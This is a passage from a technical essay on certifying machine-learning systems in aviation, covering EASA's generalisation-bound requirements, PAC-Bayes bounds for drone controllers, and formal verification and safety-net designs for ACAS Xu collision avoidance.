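Both kinds of bound need i.i.d. examples, and EASA includes this condition in its data requirements. EASA considers data representative if the applicant has sampled them independently and "according to the right distribution". For simple quantities such as altitude, time of day or image brightness, it suggests standard statistical tests that compare the distribution in the data with the expected one. It considers these tests alone too shallow for images, because nobody can list every background a camera might record.

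It therefore also describes a method from the first Daedalean report that uses a function to estimate how likely a data set is to come from the right distribution. Engineers validate the function on data they know come from that distribution, where the estimate should be high, and on data they know do not, where it should be low. They do not need to label these data, so the method takes comparatively little work. However, it can only be as good as their choice of data from outside the distribution.

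EASA requires data to be complete as well as representative. To check completeness, an applicant can divide each operating parameter into intervals and count the examples in every combination. Six parameters with ten intervals each already give a million combinations. Another suggested method is to project the data onto a two- or three-dimensional plot. The points should fill the plot evenly, and if they cluster, the applicant removes some from the clusters or adds examples elsewhere.

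This evenness conflicts with the need for data that match the distribution in operation. The construction-sign network from the first section would have an average error of 3.2% on a set with equal numbers of daylight and dusk images, instead of the 1% it has in operation. A network that was weaker in daylight would have a lower average error on such a set than in operation. The even set may still be better for training, because it has a larger share of dusk images. The obvious solution is to balance the training data and leave the test data at their natural frequencies. The plain VC formula then no longer applies, because it assumes that the training data have the right distribution. This is one more reason to prefer a test-set bound.

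The test data must also be separate from the training data. For safety-related systems, EASA wants no data point to appear in both sets. It prefers real test data, with synthetic examples added for conditions at or beyond the edge of the flight envelope. Read literally, the separation requirement is weak, because two successive frames from one landing are different data points. The rule mentioned earlier for a runway detector is much stricter, because it keeps all data from a given runway on the same side of the split.

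### What the MLEAP project found

EASA commissioned a research project to turn these objectives into workable methods. MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) is the final report on two years' work by Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. The three organisations tried out methods on three aviation tasks. The first was speech recognition for air traffic control, with a target of at most 10% of words wrong despite noise and accents. The second was finding dents and lightning damage on aircraft, with a target of 95% accuracy. The third was collision avoidance for drones, in which a network was meant to reproduce a set of lookup tables completely.

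The researchers updated a classification of generalisation bounds from the first Daedalean report and reviewed common mistakes in model development. One mistake they list is misunderstanding the bounds, because some norm-based measures correlate negatively with generalisation. Such measures define a network's complexity by the size of its weights instead of their number, and a less complex network is supposed to generalise better. If the correlation is negative, the measure tends to favour the wrong network. This undermines even the modest use that the previous section left for loose bounds, helping engineers choose between two models, because a bound can be valid for both and still rank them in the wrong order.

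The MLEAP Consortium recommends a development process that guards against other mistakes, such as a badly chosen training objective, a poor split of the data, a model of unsuitable complexity or the wrong performance measure. These practices can reduce a model's error, but they do not put a limit on it.

The results on data are weaker. The team identified more than fifteen factors that influence whether a data set is complete and representative, and drew on more than 80 publications and tools. It tested the most promising methods on small practice sets, then on larger ones, then on the aviation tasks. No method could isolate even a subset of these factors. All gave "fuzzy" information that an expert had to interpret, and the experiments with speech data produced nothing helpful. The team was still encouraged overall, and dismissed few of the methods.

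It advises engineers to use the operational design domain to specify the data before collecting them, and later to use the trained model's behaviour to find gaps and biases. This is a reasonable way to improve a model, but each correction changes the mix of examples, so the final test set has to be kept out of this process. An engineer can calculate a bound's ε and δ exactly, but the claim that the data match operating conditions still depends on expert judgement.

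### Legal status and limits on criticality

EASA describes its 2024 concept paper as a first set of usable objectives, not yet definitive guidance, and offers it as a basis for approvals until formal rules exist. Although the paper is not law, it can have force in a particular project, because EASA may refer to it in the documents that set out what an applicant has to show. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, write in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that EASA had already used it this way with several manufacturers.

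On 10 November 2025 EASA published draft formal rules for public comment in Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. EASA presents the draft as aviation's response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The rulemaking builds on the 2024 concept paper, according to EASA's terms of reference. The NPA's full title, given in the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's notice *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025), lists detailed specifications, acceptable means of compliance and guidance material. An acceptable means of compliance is one recognised way to meet a requirement, and an applicant may propose another. The draft sets up only a generic framework for Level 1 and Level 2 systems, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to build this framework into the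 rules for each branch of aviation.

EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. According to its announcement (EASA, 2026), the new issue adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and systems built on explicit symbols and rules. It also covers Level 3, where the person may be at a remote location or absent. Like its predecessor, it is guidance that feeds into later rulemaking.

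EASA's recent language on generalisation is less specific than LM-04. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests questions for regulators to ask applicants, including how they verified that the model performs its function well enough and has the necessary "generalisation and robustness properties". The question does not mention a numerical bound, but it comes from a short discussion paper that does not replace any objective.

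EASA sets firm limits on where machine learning can be used, based on how serious a failure would be. Aviation assigns each piece of software or hardware a development assurance level, broadly from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, through B (hazardous) and C (major) to D (minor). Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first accept no machine learning at levels A or B, and only models that have finished learning before they enter service. For unsupervised learning, where the training data have no labels, EASA allows only level D or its equivalents. One of the main reasons it gives is that generalisation bounds are harder to provide for this kind of learning.

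Bezzecchi and colleagues attribute the exclusion of the upper levels to a lack of operational experience and accepted assurance methods. Test-set bounds also support the exclusion. If each flight hour counts as one independent trial and the system never fails, demonstrating the required rate at 95% confidence takes about 3,000 hours for minor failures, 300,000 for major ones and three billion for catastrophic ones. EASA has therefore begun to allow machine learning at roughly the levels where a developer could hope to support the required rate with data.

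### Whether to keep the requirement

A requirement that applicants cannot meet in its classical form may encourage them to comply only on paper. A company could calculate a gap of 0.55, report it for LM-04, run a test that could hardly contradict it and mark LM-14 as complete. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a more sensible practice, in which applicants combine extensive tests on varied and difficult data with theoretical analyses such as complexity measures. This yields a bound only if someone also states and justifies ε and δ.

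The American regulator, the FAA, has a related objection to the joint European and American standard now in preparation, whose first release will cover only levels C and D. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA thinks the draft emphasises the development process too much and the finished model too little. It wants applicants to show, among other things, the model's expected error and a quantitative level of confidence. This is very close to a test-set bound, which is calculated without the training data.

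Dropping LM-04 altogether would still be a mistake. Without it, an applicant could report 99% accuracy and nothing more. The objective prescribes no method, so an exact binomial bound from fresh data can satisfy it today. Some developers argue that checking every possible input can also satisfy it when there are few enough inputs. An applicant who must name a tolerance and a confidence level before training also has to plan the test before anyone knows how well the model will perform.

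EASA should drop its emphasis on the generalisation gap, because a safety assessment needs the error in operation, which the gap alone does not provide. A network that is wrong on 20% of its training images and 20% of all others is useless, even though it has no gap. EASA would do better to ask for an upper limit on the finished model's error in operation, at a stated confidence, based on data that was not used in its development. It would also have to define what counts as one independent trial.

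## A drone controller with a bound computed from its training data

A drone that corrects its course ten times a second makes fifty steering decisions in a five-second flight. Each decision affects what the drone meets next, so the fifty are not independent examples. *PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2018) therefore counts a whole flight through a new obstacle course as one example, so only the courses have to be i.i.d. A flight scores 0 if the drone gets through and 1 if it fails, and the average score over all the courses the drone might meet is its failure rate.

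The three Princeton researchers bound this failure rate without a test set, using the same simulated courses on which they train the controller. Their method, PAC-Bayes, allows only for how far training moved from a starting point that the engineers fixed in advance, whereas the VC bound in EASA's guidance allows for every model that training could have produced. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", which refers to δ and ε. "Bayes" refers to Bayesian statistics, which also starts with one probability distribution and ends with another. David McAllester published the first PAC-Bayes theorems in 1998.

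### A hundred ways to steer

The drone is a Parrot Swing, which weighs 75 grams and flies at 2 metres a second. Its controller takes the distance to the nearest obstacle in each of 40 directions and computes a weighted sum of the inverse distances, which determines how sharply the drone turns. Close obstacles have large inverse distances, so a nearby pillar on the right makes the drone turn left.

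Two numbers determine the 40 weights. The researchers chose 5 values for one and 20 for the other, which gave them 100 controllers. Before running any simulations, they assigned each controller a probability of 1%. This distribution is called the prior. They then simulated the controllers on 1,000 random courses and used an optimisation program to shift probability towards the controllers that failed less often. The drone draws a controller at random according to the resulting distribution, called the posterior.

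The distance between the two distributions is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(P‖P₀) = Σ P(i) ln( P(i) / P₀(i) ),

where P₀(i) is the prior probability of controller i and P(i) its posterior probability. If training changes nothing, the distance is 0. If the posterior divides its probability equally among ten of the hundred controllers, the distance is ln 10, or 2.3. If it puts everything on one controller, the distance is ln 100, or 4.6, the largest value possible here.

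### The inequality

For N training courses, with probability at least 1 − δ,

C(P) ≤ Ĉ(P) + √( [ KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ) ] / (2N) ).

Here C(P) is the true failure rate and Ĉ(P) the failure rate on the training courses, both averaged over controllers drawn from the posterior.

The proof starts from a single controller chosen in advance. Its observed failure rate on N courses is very unlikely to be far from its true failure rate, as with Hoeffding's inequality. The prior therefore gives very little probability to controllers with misleading results, except in a fraction δ of training sets. Training may favour those controllers because they looked better than they are. But a posterior that gives them much more probability than the prior did is far from the prior, and the KL term grows enough to cover the error.

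Suppose the distance is 20, with 1,000 training courses and δ = 0.01. Then 2√N/δ is about 6,325, and its natural logarithm is 8.75. Adding 20 gives 28.75, dividing by 2,000 gives 0.0144, and the square root is 0.12, or 12 percentage points. Adding that to the failure rate of a controller that failed on 5% of its training courses would give a bound of 17%.

Majumdar and colleagues use this formula for training and a sharper version to compute the final bound. Like the exact binomial method, the sharper version gives a tighter bound when the failure rate is low. In the example, it reduces the bound from 17% to 12%.

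With only a hundred controllers, PAC-Bayes has no real advantage over the union bound. For the same N and δ, the union bound would add 7.0 percentage points to the training failure rate, while the PAC-Bayes formula above adds up to 8.2. PAC-Bayes helps when controllers have continuous weights, because there are infinitely many such controllers and the union bound can't cover them all.

### What the flights showed

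The upper bound on the drone's failure rate was 11.4%, at 99% confidence. The drone failed in 2 of 20 real flights through new courses. This agrees with the bound but hardly tests it, since a drone with a true failure rate of 28% would still have a one-in-twenty chance of failing at most twice.

The real flights also differed from the simulated ones to which the bound applies. The simulation used a simple model of the drone's motion, which the researchers had fitted to measurements. The Swing has no obstacle sensor, so a motion-capture system tracked the drone and the pillars, and a computer on the ground calculated what a depth sensor would have measured. A real sensor would add its own errors.

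The paper gives no simulated failure rate for the drone, but it gives one for a similar ground robot with 50 possible controllers. After training on 1,000 courses, the bound on the robot's failure rate was 12.1%, and it failed on 8.8% of 100,000 new simulated courses. With only 100 training courses, the bound was 17.8% and the measured rate was 8.7%. The extra training data tightened the bound but barely changed the failure rate.

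None of these figures is close to a safety target. At five seconds a flight, a failure rate of 11.4% would mean about 82 failures per hour of flying, while aviation allows one minor failure per thousand hours.

### Neural networks and their distance from the prior

For a neural network, the prior usually gives each weight a bell curve with a mean and a standard deviation. If training shifts one mean by one standard deviation and leaves the standard deviation unchanged, the distance grows by 0.5. A distance of 20 therefore allows 40 such shifts. If training shifts the means of a million weights by only a tenth of a standard deviation each, the distance is 5,000. With 1,000 training courses, the formula then gives a bound above 100%, which is called vacuous because every controller satisfies it.

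Majumdar and colleagues saw a mild form of this trade-off when they gave the ground robot ten adjustable weights. After 100 training courses, it failed 7.5% of the time, compared with 8.7% with the 50 fixed controllers, but the bound on its failure rate rose from 17.8% to 22.4%. They also trained a network to choose where a robot arm should grip an object. With 2,000 training objects, the bound was 29.4%, and the network failed on 18% of 1,000 new objects.

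A better prior shortens the distance. In *Probably Approximately Correct Vision-Based Planning using Motion Primitives*, Veer and Majumdar (2020) trained the prior on one set of courses and then calculated the bound from another. Their network uses a depth image to pick one of 25 short manoeuvres for a simulated drone. With 4,000 courses in the second set, the bound on the average cost was 21.6%, and the measured average cost was 18.4%.

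This cost is the share of a 12-second flight that the drone loses by crashing, so a crash after 9 seconds has a cost of 0.25. It is different from the crash rate. Even if every flight ended in a crash after 9.5 seconds, the average cost would be 21%, which is within the bound.

The same methods produced informative bounds for image classifiers. Walker and Lomuscio (2024), in *Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results*, credit Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy with the first non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks, in 2017. Those bounds on the error rate were around 16% to 22%, for networks that misclassified about 3% of handwritten digits. By 2021, María Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had lowered the bound on digits to about 1.5%, again by learning the prior from part of the data.

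Other researchers use compression. Before training, they fix a code that describes networks in bits, and a prior that halves a network's probability for each extra bit. A network that compresses to b bits is then at a distance of b × ln 2 from the prior. If it fits into 10 kilobytes, or 80,000 bits, the distance is about 55,000, and with a million training images the bound adds 17 percentage points. In 2019 Wenda Zhou and colleagues used compression to get a non-vacuous bound for ImageNet, whose photographs fall into 1,000 categories. Their bound on the error was 96.5%, compared with 99.9% for random guessing, so a non-vacuous bound can still be weak.

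Sanae Lotfi and colleagues extended compression bounds to language models in 2024. A year later, Marc Finzi and colleagues derived bounds in which the gap shrinks as language models grow, provided the training text grows in proportion. This helps explain why large models generalise. But these bounds limit the average error in predicting the next piece of text, not the rate of harmful answers, so they are little help with a safety target.

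### When the conditions change

All these bounds depend on the i.i.d. assumption, but Majumdar and colleagues also derive a version that allows for a limited distribution shift. They train the ground robot mostly among thin pillars and compute a bound that holds for any mix of courses within a KL distance of 0.0819 from the training mix. With 5,000 courses, this raises the bound from 7.0% to 19.7%. On one such mix, with thicker pillars, the robot failed about 8.2% of the time. The weakness of this version is that it needs a known limit on the shift. The researchers could calculate the 0.0819 because they generated both sets of pillars, but nobody can calculate such a limit for city streets.

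A bound can also help detect a shift. In *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021) compare a drone's average cost in new flights with its bound. If the cost exceeds the bound by more than chance allows, conditions have probably got worse. When they flew the Swing in front of a fan, the evidence of a shift grew with the wind speed, even though wind does not appear in the depth images. The method does not flag changes that do not worsen performance, such as easier courses.

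The test is not very sensitive, however. At 95% confidence, the interval-based version raises an alarm only if the average cost over ten flights, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at least 0.4 above the bound. Ten flights through narrower gaps did not trigger it. The test also needs completed flights, some of which may have ended in a crash.

A runtime monitor has to give its warning earlier. Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, trained a second network to predict crashes from the depth images, so that the drone could stop and land. They used 10,000 simulated courses for the prior and another 10,000 for the bound. In a setting where the drone crashed on 25% of courses, the bound on the monitor's error rate was 12.8%, and the error rate in simulation was 10.1%. In 30 real flights across two settings, the monitor gave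 three false alarms and missed no crashes.

These controllers were deliberately poor, and the researchers acknowledge that meaningful guarantees are hard to get for a controller that succeeds 99.9% of the time. A monitor that never raised an alarm would then be wrong only 0.1% of the time, so a 12.8% bound on the error rate would not show that a monitor was useful. The monitor is also not an independent safeguard, because it uses the same depth images as the controller.

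### Adding formal proofs

Two groups have tried to tighten statistical bounds with formal verification, which proves a property for every case in a defined set. Walker and Lomuscio start with a trained network and a region of inputs on which it has been proved to make no errors. A new input falls in this region with probability p, and only inputs outside it can produce errors, so a test set of a given size should support a tighter bound.

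For a large test set, their formula divides Hoeffding's tolerance by about √(1 + p). A region that contains 21% of all inputs (p = 0.21) would reduce the tolerance by 9%. Even a proof that covered every input would reduce it by only 29%, although the true error would then be zero. They note that the formula is not optimal in that case.

The proof also has a gap because it does not account for chance variation in how many test images fall inside the region. Suppose a network is right on a verified half of the inputs and wrong on the other half. Its true error is 50%, but its measured error depends on how many test images come from each half, and verifying one half does not reduce that variation. With a large test set and δ set to one in a million, the formula would fail about nine times in a million.

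Engineers can repair the idea by measuring the error only on test images outside the region, calculating a bound for those, and multiplying it by 1 − p. This multiplies the tolerance by √(1 − p), so halving it requires a region that contains 75% of all inputs. They must also know p or estimate it from further data. This is a remote prospect for camera images, because existing proofs cover only images very close to individual photographs. Walker and Lomuscio's work is purely theoretical, and they did not verify a network.

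Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026), in *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, verify the training process instead. Training is stable if swapping one training example for another hardly changes the trained network. The network then cannot have memorised that example, so its error on that example should be close to its error on new data.

Their program follows training step by step and keeps a lower and an upper limit for every weight. The final limits enclose every network that training could have produced if up to k examples had been different. The program then calculates how much the loss on held-out examples could vary among those networks. It repeats this for several values of k, reducing the results for larger k, and takes the largest reduced result. It multiplies this by a factor that accounts for having only one training set, which is about 3.9 with their default settings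 and δ = 0.05.

The result limits the generalisation gap averaged over all the training sets that could have been drawn, not the gap of the one network engineers have. A bound for that one network is much looser. The verified networks are also small. Most have one hidden layer of 16 units and were trained on 500 examples. In the ImageNet and language-model experiments, a large pretrained network turns each image or text into a list of numbers, and the program verifies only the small classifier that processes those numbers. The bounds get looser with each added layer because the limits on the weights widen.

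Within this range, the bounds are orders of magnitude tighter than earlier bounds that were proved rather than estimated. But most of the image experiments used 1,000 held-out examples, twice the size of the training set. A plain test-set bound computed from those examples would show, with 95% confidence and without verification, that the actual network's error is at most 3.9 percentage points above its measured error.

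### Why not just use a test set?

The same objection applies to PAC-Bayes. Majumdar and colleagues ran their ground robot on 100,000 new courses to see how tight the bound was. Those runs support a test-set bound of about 9.1% at 99% confidence, compared with 12.1% from the training data, and take about 17 minutes at a hundredth of a second per simulation. The 1,000 new objects for the robot arm support a bound of 21%, compared with 29.4% from training. Wherever fresh examples are this easy to generate, a test-set bound is the better choice.

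The comparison is closer when examples are scarce, because a test set takes examples away from training. The table compares the ground robot's published bounds with the bounds engineers could get by training on half the courses and testing on the other half. The test-based bounds use the exact binomial method at 99% confidence and assume that the robot fails on 8.0% to 8.4% of the test courses, roughly the rate the researchers measured.

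| Courses available | Measured failure rate | Training-set bound, all courses used for training | Test-set bound, half of them held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.7% | 17.8% | 21.5% |
| 500 | 8.4% | 13.5% | 13.4% |
| 1,000 | 8.8% | 12.1% | 11.7% |
| 10,000 | 8.3% | 9.6% | 9.3% |

With 100 courses the training-set bound is clearly better than the test-set bound, and with 500 or more the two differ little. This example favours PAC-Bayes because the robot has only 50 controllers to choose from. For a large network with an uninformed prior, the test-set bound would be better at every size in the table. If engineers use half their data to learn a good prior, as Veer and Majumdar did, they lose the main advantage of a training-set bound.

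The PAC-Bayes inequality also holds for all posteriors at once, so engineers can retrain on the same courses as often as they like and keep the best result, and the bound stays valid as long as they don't change the prior. A reused test set doesn't offer this protection. The difference matters most when each example is a real flight or a physical experiment that is impractical to repeat.

A training-set bound can also improve training, because it penalises controllers that fit their examples too closely. The robot arm succeeded on 82% of new objects when Majumdar and colleagues trained it to minimise the bound, and on 78% when they minimised only the training error. *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026), a review, describes using bounds both as certificates and as training objectives. *PAC-DP* (2026) uses a bound as the training objective for diffusion policies,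 which generate a robot's movements by gradually removing noise from random ones. The resulting policies succeeded more often than standard ones, especially with little training data. The experiments also included a real robot arm.

*PAC-Bayesian Optimal Control with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2025) combines a bound on the average cost with networks whose structure guarantees a stable system, where small disturbances do not grow out of control. The stability guarantee is useful because it does not depend on the training sample, whereas a bound on the average cost always allows some bad runs. For the failure rate, engineers can train with a PAC-Bayes objective, even if its bound is loose, and then calculate the figure for the safety case from new flights.

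## Aircraft collision avoidance: checking every input

A bound computed from sample flights or images always leaves some doubt about inputs outside the sample. Some systems have so few input variables that engineers can check every possible input instead. The best-studied example is ACAS X, a family of systems that detect a possible mid-air collision and recommend a manoeuvre. ACAS Xa, for airliners, tells pilots to climb or descend. ACAS Xu, for uncrewed aircraft, can also recommend turns.

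### A table too large for the aircraft

The designers of ACAS Xu described an encounter as a Markov decision process instead of writing rules for when to turn. In this model, each action can lead to several next situations with known probabilities, and collisions and needless alerts both carry a penalty. A computer calculated a score for every action in every situation and stored the scores in a table. In flight, the system looks up its situation and recommends the action with the highest score.

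Seven numbers describe the situation: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The five possible advisories are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes a grid of 120 million situations, with a score for each advisory in each situation. The grid takes up more than 2 GB, even after the designers shrank the original table by a factor of 180. Older certified aircraft computers cannot hold that much, and certifying new ones is slow and expensive. Julian and colleagues estimate that anything under 120 MB would be small enough.

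The researchers trained a neural network to reproduce the scores, and it needed only 2.4 MB. Ordinary training got the scores roughly right but often changed the advisory, because the best and second-best scores are frequently almost equal. When the table recommended a turn, the network recommended the same one 72% to 74% of the time. Penalising errors that could reverse the order of the scores raised this to 90% to 94%. In simulated encounters, the network did better than the table on most measures. The researchers attribute this to the network smoothing out the jumps between the table's grid points.

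The table also serves as a complete specification because it contains the required answer for every situation on the grid, whereas someone has to look at each road photograph to decide whether it shows a construction sign. Engineers can therefore compare the network with the table at every grid point, without sampling or a failure allowance δ. They cannot test every input between the grid points, because there are infinitely many.

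### Proving a property over a region

Formal verification deals with a whole region of inputs at once. The networks proposed for ACAS Xu consist of ReLU units. Each unit computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs max(0, z), so it either passes the sum on (active) or outputs zero (inactive). Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, illustrate their method on a tiny network with one input and two such units. With one sign changed, it becomes

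h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, −x), y = h₁ + h₂.

Suppose the engineers have to prove that y never exceeds 1.5 when x is between −1 and 1. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, starts with the range of x and calculates the range of possible values one layer at a time. Both h₁ and h₂ can be anything from 0 to 1, so the method concludes that y is between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because it adds the largest value of h₁, which occurs at x = 1, to the largest value of h₂, which occurs at x = −1.

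Splitting the range at zero solves the problem. If x is between 0 and 1, the second unit is inactive, so h₂ is 0 and y is at most 1. If x is between −1 and 0, the first unit is inactive and y is again at most 1. These two cases cover all of the infinitely many inputs in the range, so they prove the property.

Each unit that could be active or inactive can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues show that the problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast on every network. Their tool, Reluplex, searches the region for a counterexample, an input that violates the property. It uses the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities, but lets units temporarily break the max(0, z) rule and then repairs them. It avoids most of the splitting because it divides a unit into two cases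 only when it has to. If it rules out every case without finding a counterexample, it has proved the property.

### From Reluplex to the 2026 competition

Katz and colleagues tried Reluplex on 45 networks of 300 units each from an early ACAS Xu prototype. Earlier tools had handled networks with a single layer of 10 to 20 units. Katz and colleagues proved, for example, that the networks always output "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away, and never do so when it is close and on a collision course.

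Properties like these cover a single advisory, not the encounter that follows from it. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed whole encounters, in which each advisory changes the next situation. They found the prototype unsafe even assuming perfect sensors, instant obedience to advisories and an intruder that only flies straight. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, also analysed whole encounters, and verified that two simplified systems of their own, HCAS for turns and VCAS for climbs and descents, were safe.

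The tools have become much faster since 2017. Reluplex's developers and others turned the early properties into 186 queries, which originally took from seconds to days, and some never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools settled all 186, with a limit of 116 seconds per query. They proved 139 and found counterexamples to the other 47. A counterexample is a single input for which the network violates the property, and it doesn't show how often an aircraft would encounter that input.

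The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main part of the competition. It bounds each unit with sloping straight lines instead of crude intervals, splits cases where the bounds are too loose, and runs the calculations on a graphics processor. The largest network had 138 million parameters, and the tool settled all 18 queries about it, although some of them let only a single pixel vary. On a set of traffic-sign networks, no tool proved any of the 45 robustness properties, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36.

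Like other software, verification tools have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to back up a claimed counterexample, including the winner, which made one error. The runner-up, Vibecheck, made none, although its developers had built it in two months with an AI coding tool. Many of the errors were faulty counterexamples, which are easy to detect by running the network. A false proof is much more dangerous in a safety case. The organisers eventually want tools to output proofs as well as verdicts, so that a separate program can check the proofs.

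### Storing the network's mistakes

A proof that the network always agrees with the table would be more useful than a list of selected properties, but no network has been proved to do so. In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021) therefore stored the parts of the table that the network gets wrong, which they called a safety net.

The check divides the input space into boxes with grid points at the corners. With both speeds fixed and no vertical separation, only distance, direction and heading vary, which gives 304,000 three-dimensional boxes. A box passes if the table allows every advisory the network could give anywhere inside it. A fast tool checked the boxes in about 15 minutes, using guaranteed but sometimes loose limits on the network's outputs. Reluplex and another exact tool then spent 48 to 63 hours on the boxes the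 fast tool left undecided. The boxes that failed were stored in the safety net. In flight, a small program checks whether the current situation lies in a stored box. The system uses the table if it does and the network otherwise.

This covers every point in the boxes, including those between grid points. In about 13% of the boxes, the table's advisory changes within the box. The condition is slightly looser there, since the network may give any of the advisories that apply in that box.

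In August 2026, researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) published a simpler version in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026). They trained networks for HCAS and VCAS on every grid point, then ran them on the same points and stored each input for which the advisory was wrong. They held back no test data because the training data were the complete list of inputs and the aim was to memorise them. If the training data were only a sample, this would be a serious mistake.

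| | HCAS (turns) | VCAS (climbs and descents) |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points checked | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Share the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Inputs stored as errors | about 7,500 | about 810,000 |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored errors | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

A poor network increases the memory this design needs but does not cause wrong advisories. VCAS needs almost 47 times as much memory as HCAS because its networks make far more errors in total. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact file format would reduce VCAS to about 20 MiB.

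The comparison of these sizes with the 4 GiB that a full ACAS X table needs is misleading, because HCAS and VCAS have much smaller tables. Their networks' scores are used only to choose an advisory and are then discarded, so a plain table could store just the advisory for each grid point. At one byte per point, that table would take 2.1 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS. Four bits are enough to distinguish nine advisories, which would reduce VCAS to 17 MiB, less than even the compact version of the hybrid.

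The networks could still be worthwhile for a full-size system, but they would need to be considerably more accurate. Christensen and colleagues estimate that each part of the full-size ACAS Xu has 1.2 billion grid points. If the networks again got 0.35% of them wrong, each part would have about 4.2 million errors to store. At 13 bytes each, the errors for forty such parts would take up 2.2 GB, while the recent flight computer that the researchers cite has 512 MB.

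### What zero error covers

Christensen and colleagues argue that the generalisation gap is zero by construction, and that this satisfies EASA's request for generalisation bounds (objective LM-04). They are right for the grid points, and the result is stronger than any statistical bound because a change in the mix of encounters cannot invalidate it.

An aircraft is almost never exactly on a grid point, so the DLR system rounds each measurement to the nearest one. The network therefore receives only inputs that have been checked, but its advisory is right for the rounded situation, not necessarily the actual one. At a distance of 7,000 feet, the HCAS grid has steps of 2,000 feet in distance and 9 degrees in direction. Rounding can therefore shift the other aircraft's position by up to 1,000 feet towards or away from the drone and 550 feet sideways, and its heading by up to 4.5 degrees.

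It is unclear whether this makes the hybrid worse than the original. Christensen and colleagues say they chose rounding deliberately, whereas earlier implementations interpolate between the scores of neighbouring grid points. However, Julian and colleagues, whom they cite for this, write that ACAS Xu uses the nearest grid point. If so, the hybrid only has the same weakness as the original table. The 2021 version avoids the question by checking the space between grid points, though only for one pair of speeds.

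Discarding the scores also removes the means ACAS Xu uses to handle uncertain positions and multiple intruders. Julian and colleagues explain that the system allows for imperfect sensors by averaging the scores over several possible positions of the other aircraft. It can also add up the scores for several intruders. Neither is possible if the network gives only its preferred advisory, so the zero-error result applies to an encounter with one aircraft whose position the system treats as known.

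HCAS and VCAS are also heavily simplified. In HCAS both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second, or about 118 knots, while the standard for ACAS Xu covers speeds up to 600 knots. A simple range check can detect a faster intruder, but the system has no verified advisory for it. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their results as a demonstration of the method.

The table itself may also be wrong. Its scores depend on how well the designers modelled aircraft motion and weighed collisions against needless alerts. The network built by Julian and colleagues outperformed the table it was trained on, so the table was not the best possible policy. A system that reproduces the table perfectly also reproduces its faults, so engineers still have to analyse or simulate whole encounters to determine whether the system prevents collisions.

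### The network on the aircraft's computer

Most proofs treat a network as a formula over the real numbers, but a computer rounds every intermediate result, so the order of operations can change the answer. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, (10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ gives 0 because rounding the first sum drops the 1, while (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 gives 1. Two processors that add the same network's terms in a different order can therefore produce slightly different scores. If the best two scores are almost equal, as they often are in ACAS Xu, the advisory may change.

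The competition organisers met this problem when they checked counterexamples. They ran them all with the same version of the same software, and accepted that borderline cases might give different results elsewhere. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) requires developers to show that the formal model behind a proof is valid for both the network and its surroundings. For a collision-avoidance network, that includes the arithmetic of the aircraft's computer.

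Here the grid-point method has an advantage over the box proofs, because engineers can run the check on the aircraft's own computer and test the real arithmetic. If they run it only on a workstation, the stored errors are those of the workstation's network. The DLR researchers measured 46 millionths of a second per VCAS input on a workstation processor, or 28 minutes for all 36.5 million points. An aircraft computer a hundred times slower would need about two days, which is practical for a system that developers certify once.

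### Images have no such table

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, each with 256 possible levels. There are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ such images, and nobody has a rule that gives the correct label for all of them, so engineers can prove only weaker properties of image networks. The usual one is local robustness, which Delseny and colleagues define as giving the same label to any two inputs within a certain distance of each other. No useful classifier can do this everywhere, because two images on either side of the boundary between two labels can be arbitrarily close. In practice, a proof covers one image at a time, and the image's certified radius is the distance within which its label provably cannot change.

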